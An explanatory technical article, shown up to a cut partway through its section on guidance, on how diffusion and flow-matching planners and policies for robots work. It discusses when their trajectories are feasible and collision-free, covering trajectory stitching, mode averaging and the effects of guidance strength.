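# Safety of Diffusion Models Used as Planners and Policies in Control

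## What are diffusion planners and diffusion policies?

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates new data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. The method became famous for generating images, and since 2022 researchers have also used it to generate movements for robot arms, four-legged robots and self-driving cars. In these cases the data are trajectories, which are sequences of states, actions or both over time. A diffusion planner generates a whole trajectory, and the machine usually carries out only the first part before the planner generates another. A diffusion policy generates only the next short block of actions from the current observation.

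*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, the planner that much later work builds on. *Diffusion Model for Planning* (Ubukata, Li and Tei, 2024) reviewed 41 papers on diffusion-based planning and described Diffuser as a pioneering study. Because such systems move real machines, it matters whether their trajectories are physically possible and avoid people and obstacles.

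### States, actions and rewards

The state of a system describes it at one moment, for example by giving the angles and speeds of a robot's joints and the positions of the objects around it. An action is a command, such as a motor torque or a target position for the gripper. The system's dynamics $f$ determine the next state, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, from the state $s_t$ and action $a_t$ at time $t$. A robot rarely has access to the full state, so it relies on observations, mostly camera images and readings from its own joints.

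A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for each state. Reinforcement learning (RL) methods train a policy to collect as much reward as possible, where the reward $r_t$ is a number that the designer assigns to each step. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum $R(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where a factor $\gamma$ below 1 gives later rewards less weight. Many RL methods first learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. They train it by minimizing the squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, where $s'$ is the next state. They then train a second network to output actions with a high $Q$. This second network is a conventional RL policy, which maps a state to an action, or to a simple distribution over actions, in one pass.

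Learning by trial and error on a real robot is slow and can break things, so researchers often train policies on a fixed dataset of recorded trajectories instead. This is called offline reinforcement learning (RL). *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) explains as background that a policy trained naively on a fixed dataset drifts towards actions unlike any in the data, where no recordings support the value estimates. Offline methods therefore penalize actions that stray from the data. Imitation learning avoids value estimates and trains a network to copy a demonstrator's actions.

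Copying is difficult when demonstrators handle the same situation differently. If half of them steer left around a post and half steer right, a network that outputs a single action and minimises squared error will learn the average, which leads straight into the post. A diffusion model can represent both routes and sample one each time it runs, which is a large part of its appeal in control.

### Training by adding noise, generating by removing it

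Training needs only the recordings. The procedure takes a recorded trajectory $\tau^0$, picks a noise level $i$ between 1 and $N$ at random, draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and mixes the two:

$$\tau^i = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,\tau^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\epsilon$$

The fixed numbers $\bar\alpha_i$ fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $i$ rises. At $\bar\alpha_i = 0.25$, for instance, the mixture holds half of the recorded trajectory plus 0.87 times the noise. At $i = N$ practically nothing of the recording remains. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the mixture and the noise level and has to estimate the noise that went in. Its loss is the squared error of that estimate:

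$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{i,\,\epsilon,\,\tau^0}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Ho, Jain and Abbeel introduced this simplified loss for images in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), and Diffuser uses it unchanged. The loss has no term for collisions, motor limits or physical law, so anything the network learns about these constraints comes from recorded trajectories that satisfied them.

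The estimated noise has a second reading. Up to a factor that depends on the noise level, it is the negative of the score, the gradient of the log-probability of noisy data. Subtracting some of the estimated noise therefore moves a trajectory towards likelier ones. To generate, the procedure fills a blank trajectory with Gaussian noise and applies the network $N$ times. Each pass is a denoising step: from $\tau^i$ and the estimated noise the algorithm computes a mean $\mu_\theta(\tau^i, i)$, then draws the next, slightly cleaner version from a Gaussian around it,

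$$\tau^{i-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(\tau^i, i),\ \Sigma^i\big)$$

with a covariance $\Sigma^i$ that shrinks towards the end. The many small steps are there for a reason. From pure noise the network's best single guess at the clean trajectory is a blur, close to the average of everything in the dataset, and that average could run into the post. Small steps with fresh randomness let an early, accidental lean to the left grow into a definite route on the left.

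Denoising steps are distinct from the moments of execution time that a plan covers. Janner and colleagues write $s_t^i$ for the state planned for moment $t$ in the draft at noise level $i$. They used 20 denoising steps to produce a plan 32 moments long for simulated walking and hopping robots, and 100 denoising steps to produce a plan of 128 moments for stacking blocks. Each denoising step revises all the moments together, so halfway through denoising the draft is still noisy but covers the complete motion, and the robot has not yet carried out any of it. A condition that holds from one denoising step to the next therefore describes successive drafts of a plan, and a further argument is needed to connect it, in either direction, to a condition on how the machine behaves from one moment to the next.

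### Diffuser

The older way to plan with a learned model has two parts: a network that predicts the next state, and an optimiser that searches for the action sequence with the highest predicted reward. Janner and colleagues point out that a strong optimiser tends to find the places where the network is wrong, and to return plans that look good only on paper. Diffuser merges the two parts. It treats a trajectory $\tau$ as a two-dimensional array, much like a small image, with one column for each moment. The column for moment $t$ holds the numbers that describe the state $s_t$, with those for the action $a_t$ below them.

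Diffuser denoises all timesteps of a plan at once rather than in chronological order. This matters for planning because the right next state depends on where the trajectory must end as well as where it begins. Within one denoising step, each timestep depends only on nearby ones, because the network convolves along the time axis. Over many denoising steps, this local consistency extends across the whole plan. It also lets Diffuser join segments of different recorded trajectories into a route that appears in none of them.

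So far the model only produces trajectories like those in its data. To make it pursue a task, Janner and colleagues sample from a tilted distribution:

$$\tilde p_\theta(\tau) \propto p_\theta(\tau)\, h(\tau)$$

Here $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the learned distribution and $h(\tau)$ is large for trajectories that suit the task. The first factor reflects the physics and behavior learned from the training data and the second represents the goal, so the same trained model can serve many tasks with different $h$. The product would offer some safety assurance if $p_\theta$ matched the training distribution exactly, because any trajectory outside that distribution's support (the set of trajectories to which it gives non-zero probability) would have zero probability, however high its reward. But the match is only approximate, and Diffuser samples from the product only approximately because exact sampling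 is not possible in practice, so it lacks this assurance.

For rewards, the choice is $h(\tau) = \exp(\mathcal{J}(\tau))$, where $\mathcal{J}$ is the total reward of the trajectory. Each denoising step draws from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Near $\mu$, the algorithm replaces $\mathcal{J}$ by a straight-line approximation with slope $\nabla\mathcal{J}(\mu)$. A Gaussian multiplied by the exponential of a linear function is again a Gaussian with the same covariance, and its mean has moved by $\Sigma\nabla\mathcal{J}(\mu)$. Diffuser multiplies this shift by a guidance scale $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\bar\alpha_i$ of the noise schedule), so the new mean is

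$$\mu + \alpha\,\Sigma\,\nabla\mathcal{J}(\mu)$$

Changing the denoising steps in this way to steer the result towards a reward, goal or constraint is called guidance. Diffuser's version comes from classifier guidance for images, for which Janner and colleagues cite Dhariwal and Nichol's *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021). In that method, a classifier's gradient pushes the image towards a chosen class.

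In Diffuser, the gradient comes from a separate network trained to predict returns. It is trained on noisy trajectories because it must provide a usable gradient for partly denoised ones. *Simple Hierarchical Planning with Diffusion* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives its loss as $\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert R(\tau) - \mathcal{J}_\phi(\tau^i)\rVert^2\right]$, the squared error between the return of the clean trajectory and the prediction from the noisy one. Guidance moves trajectories towards higher predicted returns, and the predictions contain errors, so the old problem of an optimiser exploiting a faulty model can recur.

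The full planning loop runs as follows.

1. Observe the current state $s$ and fill the array $\tau^N$ with Gaussian noise.
2. For each denoising step from $i = N$ down to 1, let the network compute the mean $\mu$ from the current draft.
3. Shift the mean by $\alpha\Sigma^i\nabla\mathcal{J}(\mu)$ and draw the next draft $\tau^{i-1}$ from a Gaussian around the shifted mean.
4. Overwrite the first state in the draft with the true current state $s$, then return to step 2 until no noise is left.
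5. Execute the first action of the finished plan, observe the new state and begin again.

The main parameter to tune is $\alpha$. Janner and colleagues set it to 0.1 for nearly all tasks but to 0.0001 for one dataset of a hopping robot, and report that much shorter plans also needed a smaller value. Since the shift is proportional to $\Sigma^i$, guidance moves the plan most in the early, noisy steps and hardly at all in the last ones.

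Step 4 is a case of inpainting, an image-editing term for filling in the missing part of a picture around the existing pixels. To make the plan end at a certain place, a user overwrites the last state in the same way after every denoising step, and the model fills in the columns between. In the tilted distribution, $h$ is then an infinitely sharp spike at the required values and constant over the rest of the plan. For mazes, Janner and colleagues fixed both start and goal like this and ran the resulting plan to the end without replanning. Inpainting sets the chosen states exactly, but it does not force the neighbouring states to connect to them, and no denoising step follows the final overwriting to smooth out a jump.

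Executing one action and then replanning is called receding-horizon control, a standard technique in engineering. It corrects errors early, but it repeats the entire denoising process at every execution step. Janner and colleagues reduced this computation by adding a little noise to the previous plan and denoising from there. On one walking task, this took a tenth as many denoising steps and performed slightly worse. Chen and colleagues split planning between two models, one that generates widely spaced subgoals and another that fills in the states and actions between them.

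### Decision Diffuser

Ajay and colleagues changed two things in this design. Their planner, Decision Diffuser, generates states only. Sequences of joint torques jump about far more than sequences of positions and are harder to model, and in some problems the actions are discrete choices. To recover the actions, a separate inverse dynamics model takes two consecutive planned states and returns the action that should lead from one to the other:

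$$a_t = f_\phi(s_t, s_{t+1})$$

The inverse dynamics network learns from the same recordings which action leads from one state to the next. On the three datasets of a simulated hopping robot where Ajay and colleagues compared the designs, the version with inverse dynamics scored higher than the one that generated states and actions together. However, this design creates a safety risk because the network returns an action for any pair of states, even if no action can connect them. If the plan contains an impossible jump, the robot still receives a command and ends up somewhere other than the planned state.

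The other change concerns guidance. Classifier guidance, written in terms of the estimated noise, is

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i) - \omega\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\;\nabla_{\tau^i}\log p_\phi(y \mid \tau^i)$$

where $y$ is the property wanted, $p_\phi$ the classifier and $\omega$ the guidance scale. When $y$ is a high return, the classifier amounts to a value function, with all the trouble of training one. Decision Diffuser uses classifier-free guidance instead, which Ho and Salimans proposed for images in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). One network learns to estimate the noise both with and without the label $y$: during training the procedure replaces the label at random with a blank, $\varnothing$. Generation then combines the two estimates:

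$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, \varnothing, i) + \omega\big(\epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, y, i) - \epsilon_\theta(\tau^i, \varnothing, i)\big)$$

By Bayes' rule, the gradient of $\log p(y \mid \tau)$ equals the gradient of $\log p(\tau \mid y)$ minus that of $\log p(\tau)$, so the difference in the brackets replaces a separately trained classifier. The label has no effect when $\omega = 0$. When $\omega = 1$, the model samples trajectories like those with that label in the data, and when $\omega > 1$, it extrapolates beyond them.

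Ajay and colleagues scale all returns in the dataset to lie between 0 and 1 and ask for good behaviour by setting $y = 1$. The label can also mark a constraint that a recorded trajectory satisfied or a skill it displayed, and a user can combine several labels by adding their guidance terms. Ajay and colleagues also scale down the random part of each denoising step to keep plans closer to the model's mean, which they call low-temperature sampling. Otherwise the loop resembles Diffuser's. The planner overwrites the beginning of the plan with the last few observed states, denoises the plan, reads off the next planned state, computes one action, executes it and plans again.

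Ajay and colleagues argue that their method avoids the distribution shift of offline RL because it fits the recorded data directly and needs no value function. This holds during training, where no value estimate pulls the model away from the recordings. At run time, however, the robot's own small errors, a large $\omega$ or a changed room can still give the network inputs unlike any in the recordings.

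### Diffusion Policy

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, gave up planning in favour of speed. Their model does not generate future states at all. It takes the latest observations $O_t$, usually camera images, and denoises only an action chunk $A_t$, the block of consecutive actions that the policy outputs at once. Each denoising step has the form

$$A_t^{i-1} = c\,\big(A_t^i - \eta\,\epsilon_\theta(O_t, A_t^i, i) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)\big)$$

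in which the noise schedule sets $c$, $\eta$ and $\sigma$. The training loss is the familiar one with the observation as an extra input: the squared error between the noise added to a demonstrated chunk and the network's estimate of it. The observation stays fixed throughout denoising, so the system processes the camera images once per chunk, however many denoising steps follow. The data are human demonstrations and, in the basic method, there is neither a reward nor guidance. Some other diffusion policies do use rewards. One of them, Diffusion-QL, trains the denoising network to imitate the data and to favour actions with a high $Q$ at the same time.

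The policy takes the last $T_o$ observations as input, predicts $T_p$ actions, and executes the first $T_a$ before taking new observations. In simulation, Chi and colleagues found that $T_a = 8$ worked best for most tasks. With shorter blocks, the policy can switch back and forth between two ways of doing the task, and with longer ones it reacts too late. On one of their real robots, the policy issued ten commands a second. At that rate, eight actions take 0.8 seconds, and new images don't affect the arm's motion during that time.

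In these experiments, a robot has to push a T-shaped block and can go around it to the left or right, just as demonstrators can pass the post on either side. Diffusion Policy used both routes about equally often across runs and kept to one route within each run. Two older imitation methods favoured one side, and another failed to commit to either. On a physical version of the task, Diffusion Policy succeeded in 95% of trials, compared with 20% and 0% for the best versions of two older methods.

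Chi and colleagues also work through a linear case that can be solved by hand. The system follows $s_{t+1} = F s_t + G a_t$ plus a random disturbance, and the demonstrator always chooses $a_t = -K s_t$. For a chunk of one action, the ideal denoising network outputs a multiple of $a + Ks$, the gap between the noisy action and the demonstrator's, and repeated denoising closes that gap to give $-Ks$. For an action $t'$ steps ahead, the right answer is $-K(F-GK)^{t'} s_t$. This depends on $F$ and $G$, so a policy that predicts a chunk of several actions correctly must have implicitly learned the dynamics, even though it never outputs a state. The lack of states makes a policy's output harder for a separate program to check than a planner's. Diffuser outputs the states that the robot should pass through, which a program can compare with a map of obstacles, but to check a list of torques, the program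 first needs a model of the robot to predict the resulting motion. Target positions for the gripper, which Chi and colleagues found to work better than velocities, are easier to check than torques but harder than planned states.

Many current robot models use flow matching instead of diffusion. The network learns the velocity along a straight line from a noise sample to a recorded action chunk. To generate an action chunk, the model starts from noise and follows the learned velocity in a few steps, normally without adding fresh noise along the way. Physical Intelligence's π0 family works this way, including π0.5 and the newer π0.7. According to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), π0.5 is still widely used as a base for fine-tuning.

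Denoising steps are separate from the robot's time steps. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) uses 5 denoising steps to generate a chunk of 50 actions, and the robot executes 15 or 25 of them before switching to the next chunk. Most of the robots run at 50 actions per second, so a chunk covers one second of movement and the robot uses 0.3 or 0.5 seconds of it. On a heavier arm that runs at 20 actions per second, the same 5 denoising steps generate 2.5 seconds of movement. The robot keeps moving while the network computes, so training simulates delays of up to 240 milliseconds to prepare the model for this. To speed up denoising, *MambaAct* (2026) replaces the part of π0.5 that runs at every denoising step with one a tenth of the size, and reports 59% less denoising time on a real robot.

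Ai and colleagues also use classifier-free guidance to get fast, high-quality execution. Their formula starts from the labelled estimate, whereas Ajay and colleagues' starts from the blank one, so Ai and colleagues' guidance weights of 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2 correspond to $\omega$ = 2.3, 2.7 and 3.2 in Ajay and colleagues' formula. Guidance scales from different papers can be compared only after checking the formula each paper uses.

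### Four meanings of "safe"

Papers on these systems use "safe" for at least four properties. For example, a hospital robot might be trained on recordings of staff driving it down the middle of a corridor, where somebody later parks a bed.

*Does the plan resemble the data?* A plan straight down the middle resembles the data, but it goes through the bed. Researchers often describe resemblance as closeness to the data manifold, the thin region of trajectory space that the recorded trajectories lie near. Resemblance is the only one of the four properties that the training loss rewards directly.

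A plan may have to meet a constraint, such as keeping every planned position at least 30 centimetres from the bed. Guidance, inpainting and labels are all meant to make the plan meet the constraint, and a program can check whether it does before the robot moves. The program can check only constraints that somebody has written down, and it checks them only at the time steps in the plan, not during the motion between them.

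A trajectory is dynamically feasible if the real system could follow it, given its physics and actuator limits. For example, a plan that moves a wheeled robot half a metre sideways within a twentieth of a second may keep it clear of a bed at every planned moment, but no wheeled robot could follow that plan. Neither Diffuser nor Decision Diffuser checks its plans for dynamic feasibility. Their plans are feasible to the extent that they resemble feasible trajectories in the training data, so moving a plan away from that data to satisfy a constraint can make it infeasible.

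The safety of the executed motion has to be judged by what the robot does during execution, with its tracking errors, computing delays and people who step into its way. Replanning can make the motion safer or more dangerous. A bad plan may do no harm if the robot executes only its first action and the next plan is better. But a planner may also alternate between sound routes to the left and right of a bed, and a robot that follows only the beginning of each will drive into the bed.

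## Can a planner produce plans unlike its data, and are they safe?

A diffusion planner without guidance only samples from the distribution it has learned, but in practice it also produces plans that match no recording. Some of these are useful new routes, and others run through walls. This weakens the main argument for the planner's safety, which is that its plans should resemble the recorded ones, and the recorded ones worked.

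### Why sampling looks safer than optimizing

An optimizer that searches a learned dynamics model tends to exploit the model's errors. Suppose a model is right about 9,999 action sequences in 10,000 but wrongly predicts that the remaining one lets a robot arm pass through a table. A sequence picked at random will almost never contain the error. An optimizer that compares a million sequences will find about a hundred that do, and will select from them if going through the table earns more reward. Janner and colleagues write that plans found this way often look more like adversarial examples (inputs tuned to make a network fail) than like good trajectories. Researchers who plan with learned models therefore tend to use simple optimizers, such as one that tries random action sequences and keeps the best.

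The errors also cluster in states that the data covers poorly. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) found this in networks that predict what an environment will do next. Their errors included impossible events, such as a ball in the video game Pong teleporting back into play after a point. Nothing keeps an optimizer out of poorly covered states. A diffusion planner seldom enters them, because it draws plans roughly as often as similar ones occur in its recordings. The procedure also doesn't favour a plan because the model is wrong about it.

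Janner and colleagues used Diffuser as an ordinary dynamics model inside MPPI, a conventional optimizer that tries many random action sequences, and the combination did no better than random. They conclude that Diffuser works because it merges the model with the planner. The result fits that explanation, but weak search by MPPI could also account for much of the failure. In their maze tests, MPPI averaged 16 points against Diffuser's 120 even though it had the true dynamics and therefore no model errors to exploit.

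The protection also weakens when the planner selects among samples. Many planners draw a batch of candidate plans, score each with a learned value function and execute the first action of the highest-scoring plan. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) points out that the score reflects long-term desirability, not whether the robot can carry out the first step, so the chosen plan may begin with an implausible step. Picking the best of many samples is a mild form of optimization and can favour the same kind of error.

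### Likely plans and safe plans

A plan that resembles the recorded data is only as safe as the recorded behaviour. If the recorded drivers followed other cars too closely, a planner that models them perfectly will do so about as often. The recordings may also predate a safety constraint. If a hospital closes a corridor to robots, a planner trained on recordings of robots using it will still be likely to plan routes through it, and further training on the same data won't change that.

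Planners trained on good recordings can still produce unsafe plans. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) describes a simulated car that has to turn left across heavy oncoming traffic. The right manoeuvre is to wait and then turn slowly. A diffusion planner trained to give the most likely trajectory produced a smooth, natural-looking left turn and collided. The turn had a typical shape, but that shape is safe only when the oncoming lane is clear. Robots in unfamiliar clutter have a similar problem. In *GeoSDF-Diff* (2026), two earlier diffusion planners succeeded in 39.8% and 36.7% of cases, compared with 65.2% for one that used distances to the obstacles during denoising.

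A planner can compute whether a trajectory is feasible without estimating how likely it is. *Training-Free Diffusion Planning with Analytical Local Scores* (Fatemi, Liang and Fioretto, 2026) replaces the trained network with formulas. Its target distribution gives zero probability to any trajectory that enters an obstacle, comes too close to another robot or exceeds a speed limit, and it favours smooth trajectories among the rest. By design, it discards all information about which feasible trajectories a demonstrator would prefer. A planner trained on recordings models those preferences but does not check feasibility. The training-free method planned paths for 300 simulated robots among 100 obstacles in under 6 seconds.

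### New plans from old pieces

Some diffusion models produce outputs very close to their training data. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) found that a diffusion policy's output nearly matched a single training demonstration, and still resembled the demonstrations when the input was unfamiliar. Planners can produce plans that differ more from their data. Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser only on straight paths, and it generated V-shaped paths that follow one straight path to where it crosses another, then continue along the second.

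The planner can produce the V because its network has a small receptive field, so each denoising step adjusts each position in the plan using only nearby positions. Along either arm of the V, every short stretch matches a recording. At the crossing, a window of two positions still matches a recording, because some recorded path leaves the crossing in each direction. Only a wider window contains the turn, which appears in no recording. A network that processed the whole plan at once would receive an input unlike any recording, because the plan starts on one line and ends on the other.

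*Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models* (O'Mahoney, Yu and Havoutis, 2025) tested this explanation on a robot arm with a flow-matching planner. The recorded motions formed a cross, and each ran between opposite ends. In the test, the planner had to produce motions between ends that no recording connected. Inpainting fixes the first and last states of a plan, so the researchers measured the distance from each of these to the planned state next to it, which they call the stitching error.

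A convolutional network with inpainting had an error of 0.16. The error rose to 0.71 when the same network received the start and goal as direct inputs, which makes them available at every moment of the plan. A transformer, in which every moment can draw on every other, had an error of 1.73 with direct inputs. Restricting the model's view to nearby moments was not enough by itself, because the best design's error rose from 0.16 to 0.81 when the data was collected without random noise on the robot's actions. O'Mahoney and colleagues suggest that the noise breaks up fixed patterns among the joints, so the model can cross from one recorded motion to another.

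A plan that joins two trajectories where they cross may be impossible to execute. A vehicle that reaches the crossing at high speed can't turn sharply onto the second trajectory, even though the positions match. *DDAT* (2025) notes that Diffuser has no dynamics model to prevent infeasible plans.

### Joining short segments into long plans

Later work deliberately joins segments to plan routes much longer than any in the training data. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (Luo, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) introduced CompDiffuser, which divides a long plan into overlapping segments and fills each with noise. At every denoising step, the network receives one segment and the noisy overlaps of its neighbours, so the segments influence one another as they form. The algorithm finally blends the overlaps to produce a single plan.

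CompDiffuser was trained on paths covering at most four blocks of a simulated maze and tested on routes of up to 30 blocks. In the largest maze, it reached the goal in 68% of runs with a moving point and 65% with a four-legged "ant". On three other mazes, it succeeded in every run, while Decision Diffuser, which generates the plan in one piece, succeeded in 0%, 30% and 0% of runs.

These rates make the plans look better than they are. An agent succeeds if it ends close to the goal, even if it touches a wall on the way, and the planner could replan whenever the agent lost track of the old plan. Without replanning, the success rates in the largest maze fell to 53% for the point and 27% for the ant. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that errors can build up along a chain of segments and make the whole plan infeasible.

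For example, suppose every recorded path passes a post with a radius of 30 centimetres, half of them one metre to its left (position −1) and half one metre to its right (+1). Two segments of a plan overlap at the moment the robot passes the post. If one segment's draft has drifted left and the other's right, the network predicts −1 from the first and +1 from the second. The average is 0, the centre of the post. The two corrections nearly cancel there, so further denoising may leave the plan where it is.

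*Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* (Lee, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls this mode-averaging, where a mode is a cluster of high probability, such as one of the two routes. If ten segments each settled on a side independently, they would all agree only once in 512 attempts. Denoising links neighbouring segments, so agreement falls more slowly as segments are added, but the share of valid plans in the paper's toy example still dropped sharply as plans grew longer. In the largest ant maze, only 15% to 60% of CompDiffuser's plans avoided the walls, depending on the task.

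Letting one segment overwrite the other avoids averaging them but can leave a jump from left to right. Sun, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning*, trace the problem to how the segments are combined mathematically. A score must be the gradient of some function, and they prove that, under fairly general conditions, the combined update from overlapping segments is not. The long plan then has no overall distribution for denoising to sample from, so the argument that plans resemble the data holds at best for the separate segments.

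The cause is a one-way dependence: the prediction for a segment's interior changes with the states at its boundary, but the usual joining rules leave out the reverse effect. Sun and colleagues restore it with an energy that adds up the disagreement in all segments. Leaving out the weights for overlaps, it is

$$E(\tau) = \sum_k \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert \tau_k - \mu_k(b_k) \rVert^2$$

where $\tau_k$ is the current draft of segment $k$, $b_k$ its boundary states, $\mu_k(b_k)$ the network's prediction from that boundary and $\sigma$ the noise level. Moving downhill on $E$ pulls the interior towards the prediction and also shifts the boundary towards states that suit the interior. If half a segment lies left of the post, its ends feel a pull to the left as well.

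Lee and colleagues use a different correction, which adds noise to an estimate of the finished plan, denoises it again and measures how far the result lies from the estimate. A plan that passes the post on either side comes back almost unchanged, but the network pushes a plan that goes through the middle towards one side. Guidance then favours plans that change little and penalizes disagreement in the overlaps. *Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which plans in video, also enforces agreement between estimates of the clean segments, because averaging the noisy drafts proved unstable.

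| Success in the largest mazes | Method | Point | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | CompDiffuser | 68% | 65% |
| Sun and colleagues | CompDiffuser | 77% | 72% |
| Sun and colleagues | with energy correction | 84% | 82% |
| Lee and colleagues | CompDiffuser | 69% | 67% |
| Lee and colleagues | with their guidance | 100% | 89% |

Both corrections help within their own comparisons, but CompDiffuser's score with the moving point differs by nine percentage points between papers, more than the seven points the energy correction adds there. The gap is larger for a simulated humanoid in the largest maze, where Luo and colleagues report 67% for CompDiffuser, while Lee and colleagues measured 44%, and 62% with their guidance.

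### Blends inside a single network

A planner that generates the whole plan at once has no overlaps to average, but it could still blend two routes. Let $x^0$ be the position at which a recorded path passes the post, either −1 or +1, and $x^i$ the same position at noise level $i$. The best possible estimate of $x^0$ is

$$\hat x^0 = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\;x^i}{1-\bar\alpha_i}\right)$$

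For a draft 3 centimetres to the right of centre, the best estimate early in denoising, at $\bar\alpha_i = 0.25$, is 2 centimetres to the right. Near the end, at $\bar\alpha_i = 0.99$, it is 99 centimetres to the right, and for a draft 3 centimetres to the left it is 99 centimetres to the left. The estimate therefore has to change by almost two metres as the draft moves 6 centimetres. If a trained network spreads this change over 60 centimetres, its estimate for the draft 3 centimetres to the right is only 10 centimetres to the right, and a plan that ends there goes through the post.

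Aithal, Maini and colleagues observed this smoothing in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024). They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, then drew 100 million samples from it. Some landed between neighbouring clusters, where the true distribution has practically no probability. Such samples became rarer with more training data, more denoising steps and wider gaps between clusters. They saw none when they replaced the network with the exact score. They found a related effect in an image model, which repeated a shape in about 5% of its samples although none of its training pictures did.

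Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, proved that a sampler without fresh noise can get stuck near the midpoint between two modes even when the score is exact rather than smoothed. The midpoint repels the draft, but so weakly at close range that denoising may finish before the draft escapes. Fresh noise knocks the draft away from the midpoint. In their experiments, the noisy sampler made fewer such errors no matter how many steps the noiseless one took, and a few noisy steps near the end reduced the noiseless sampler's errors. Flow-matching robot policies also normally run without fresh noise, so the result is relevant to them, though Ashiq and colleagues did not test any.

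Both studies used images and artificial clusters of points, not trajectories. The maze experiments do show blended routes in trajectories, but the blending comes mainly from combining segments. In Chi and colleagues' block-pushing experiments, the policy kept to one side within each run. None of these studies measured how often a planner blends two routes within a single segment. If the finding about gaps carries over to trajectories, thin obstacles would be riskier than wide ones, because the routes around them lie closer together.

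### What makes a new plan valid

The recordings contain neither the V-shaped path nor the path through the post. A planner that could not produce either would be of little use when no recording connects the start to the goal, so the ability to produce paths unlike the data is both useful and hazardous. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) notes that some interpolations between modes are errors, while others combine attributes in ways that users want. On an open floor, a path midway between two recorded routes is as good as either.

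Whether a new plan is valid depends on the robot and the room, and the plan's distance from the recordings is only a rough guide. The robot must be able to make every transition, including the one at a join, where velocities must match as well as positions. The whole motion must also clear the current obstacles. The test used by Lee and colleagues can detect a path through the old post, which every recording avoids, but it cannot detect a path through a bed left in the corridor last night. Explicit conditions can also miss invalid plans. The speed limit used by Fatemi and colleagues restricts only the distance between consecutive positions, so a V-shaped path can satisfy it at full speed even if the vehicle is too heavy to take the corner. Their smoothness term makes such a corner less likely but does not rule it out.

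## What happens to a plan when guidance is made stronger?

Most of the planners described so far worked without a reward, or with only a start and a goal fixed. Engineers add guidance and raise its scale to get faster or more successful behaviour. If sampling were exact, no scale could push a plan outside the support of the data, but real planners only approximate it. In experiments, their performance usually rises with the scale up to a point and then falls.

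### The exact case

Suppose a planner could sample exactly from the tilted distribution

$$\tilde p_\omega(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\,\exp(\omega\,\mathcal{J}(\tau))$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the training data, $\mathcal{J}$ the reward and $\omega$ the guidance scale. Wherever $p$ is zero, the product is zero too, so the scale only redistributes probability among plans inside the support. Take a plan that is a thousand times rarer than another but earns one more unit of reward. At $\omega = 6.9$ the two are equally likely, and at $\omega = 13.8$ the rare one is a thousand times likelier. Very strong guidance therefore picks out the highest-reward plans in the support, and these are often extreme ones, such as the fastest recorded run or the tightest pass around a corner.

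For a worked example, let $x$ be a robot's sideways offset from the centre line of a corridor. In the data, $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2 metres. The reward is the offset itself, and a wall stands at 0.5 metres. Multiplying the two factors and completing the square gives

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{0.08}\right)\exp(\omega x) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-0.04\,\omega)^2}{0.08}\right)$$

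This is again a normal distribution with the same spread, and its mean moves 4 centimetres per unit of $\omega$. The last column of the table shows the result if the data stop at the wall.

| $\omega$ | Mean offset, normal data | Plans past the wall, normal data | Plans within 5 cm of the wall, data cut off at 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 0.2 m | 7% | 4% |
| 12.5 | 0.5 m | 50% | 20% |
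| 25 | 1.0 m | 99% | 52% |

At $\omega = 25$, almost every plan in this example goes through the wall, even though the sampling is perfect. This happens because the normal distribution gives a small probability to offsets that no real robot could have had, and guidance multiplies that probability.

With the data cut off at 0.5 metres, no plan passes the wall at any guidance scale, but stronger guidance brings the plans closer to it. At $\omega = 25$, half of them come within 5 centimetres of the wall, and at $\omega = 100$ the average gap is about 1 centimetre. At these scales, a robot that follows its plans to within 5 centimetres would often scrape the wall, even though every plan stays within the support of the data.

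### What takes real plans off the support

A trained network's outputs are smooth, so it can't reproduce a sharp edge like the one at 0.5 metres. Suppose the learned distribution matches the cut-off data except for one plan in a million, which it places at 0.7 metres, inside the wall. Exact guidance raises the share of such plans to 2% at $\omega = 25$ and 90% at $\omega = 50$. An error too rare to show up in tests of the unguided planner can therefore appear in most of the guided planner's plans.

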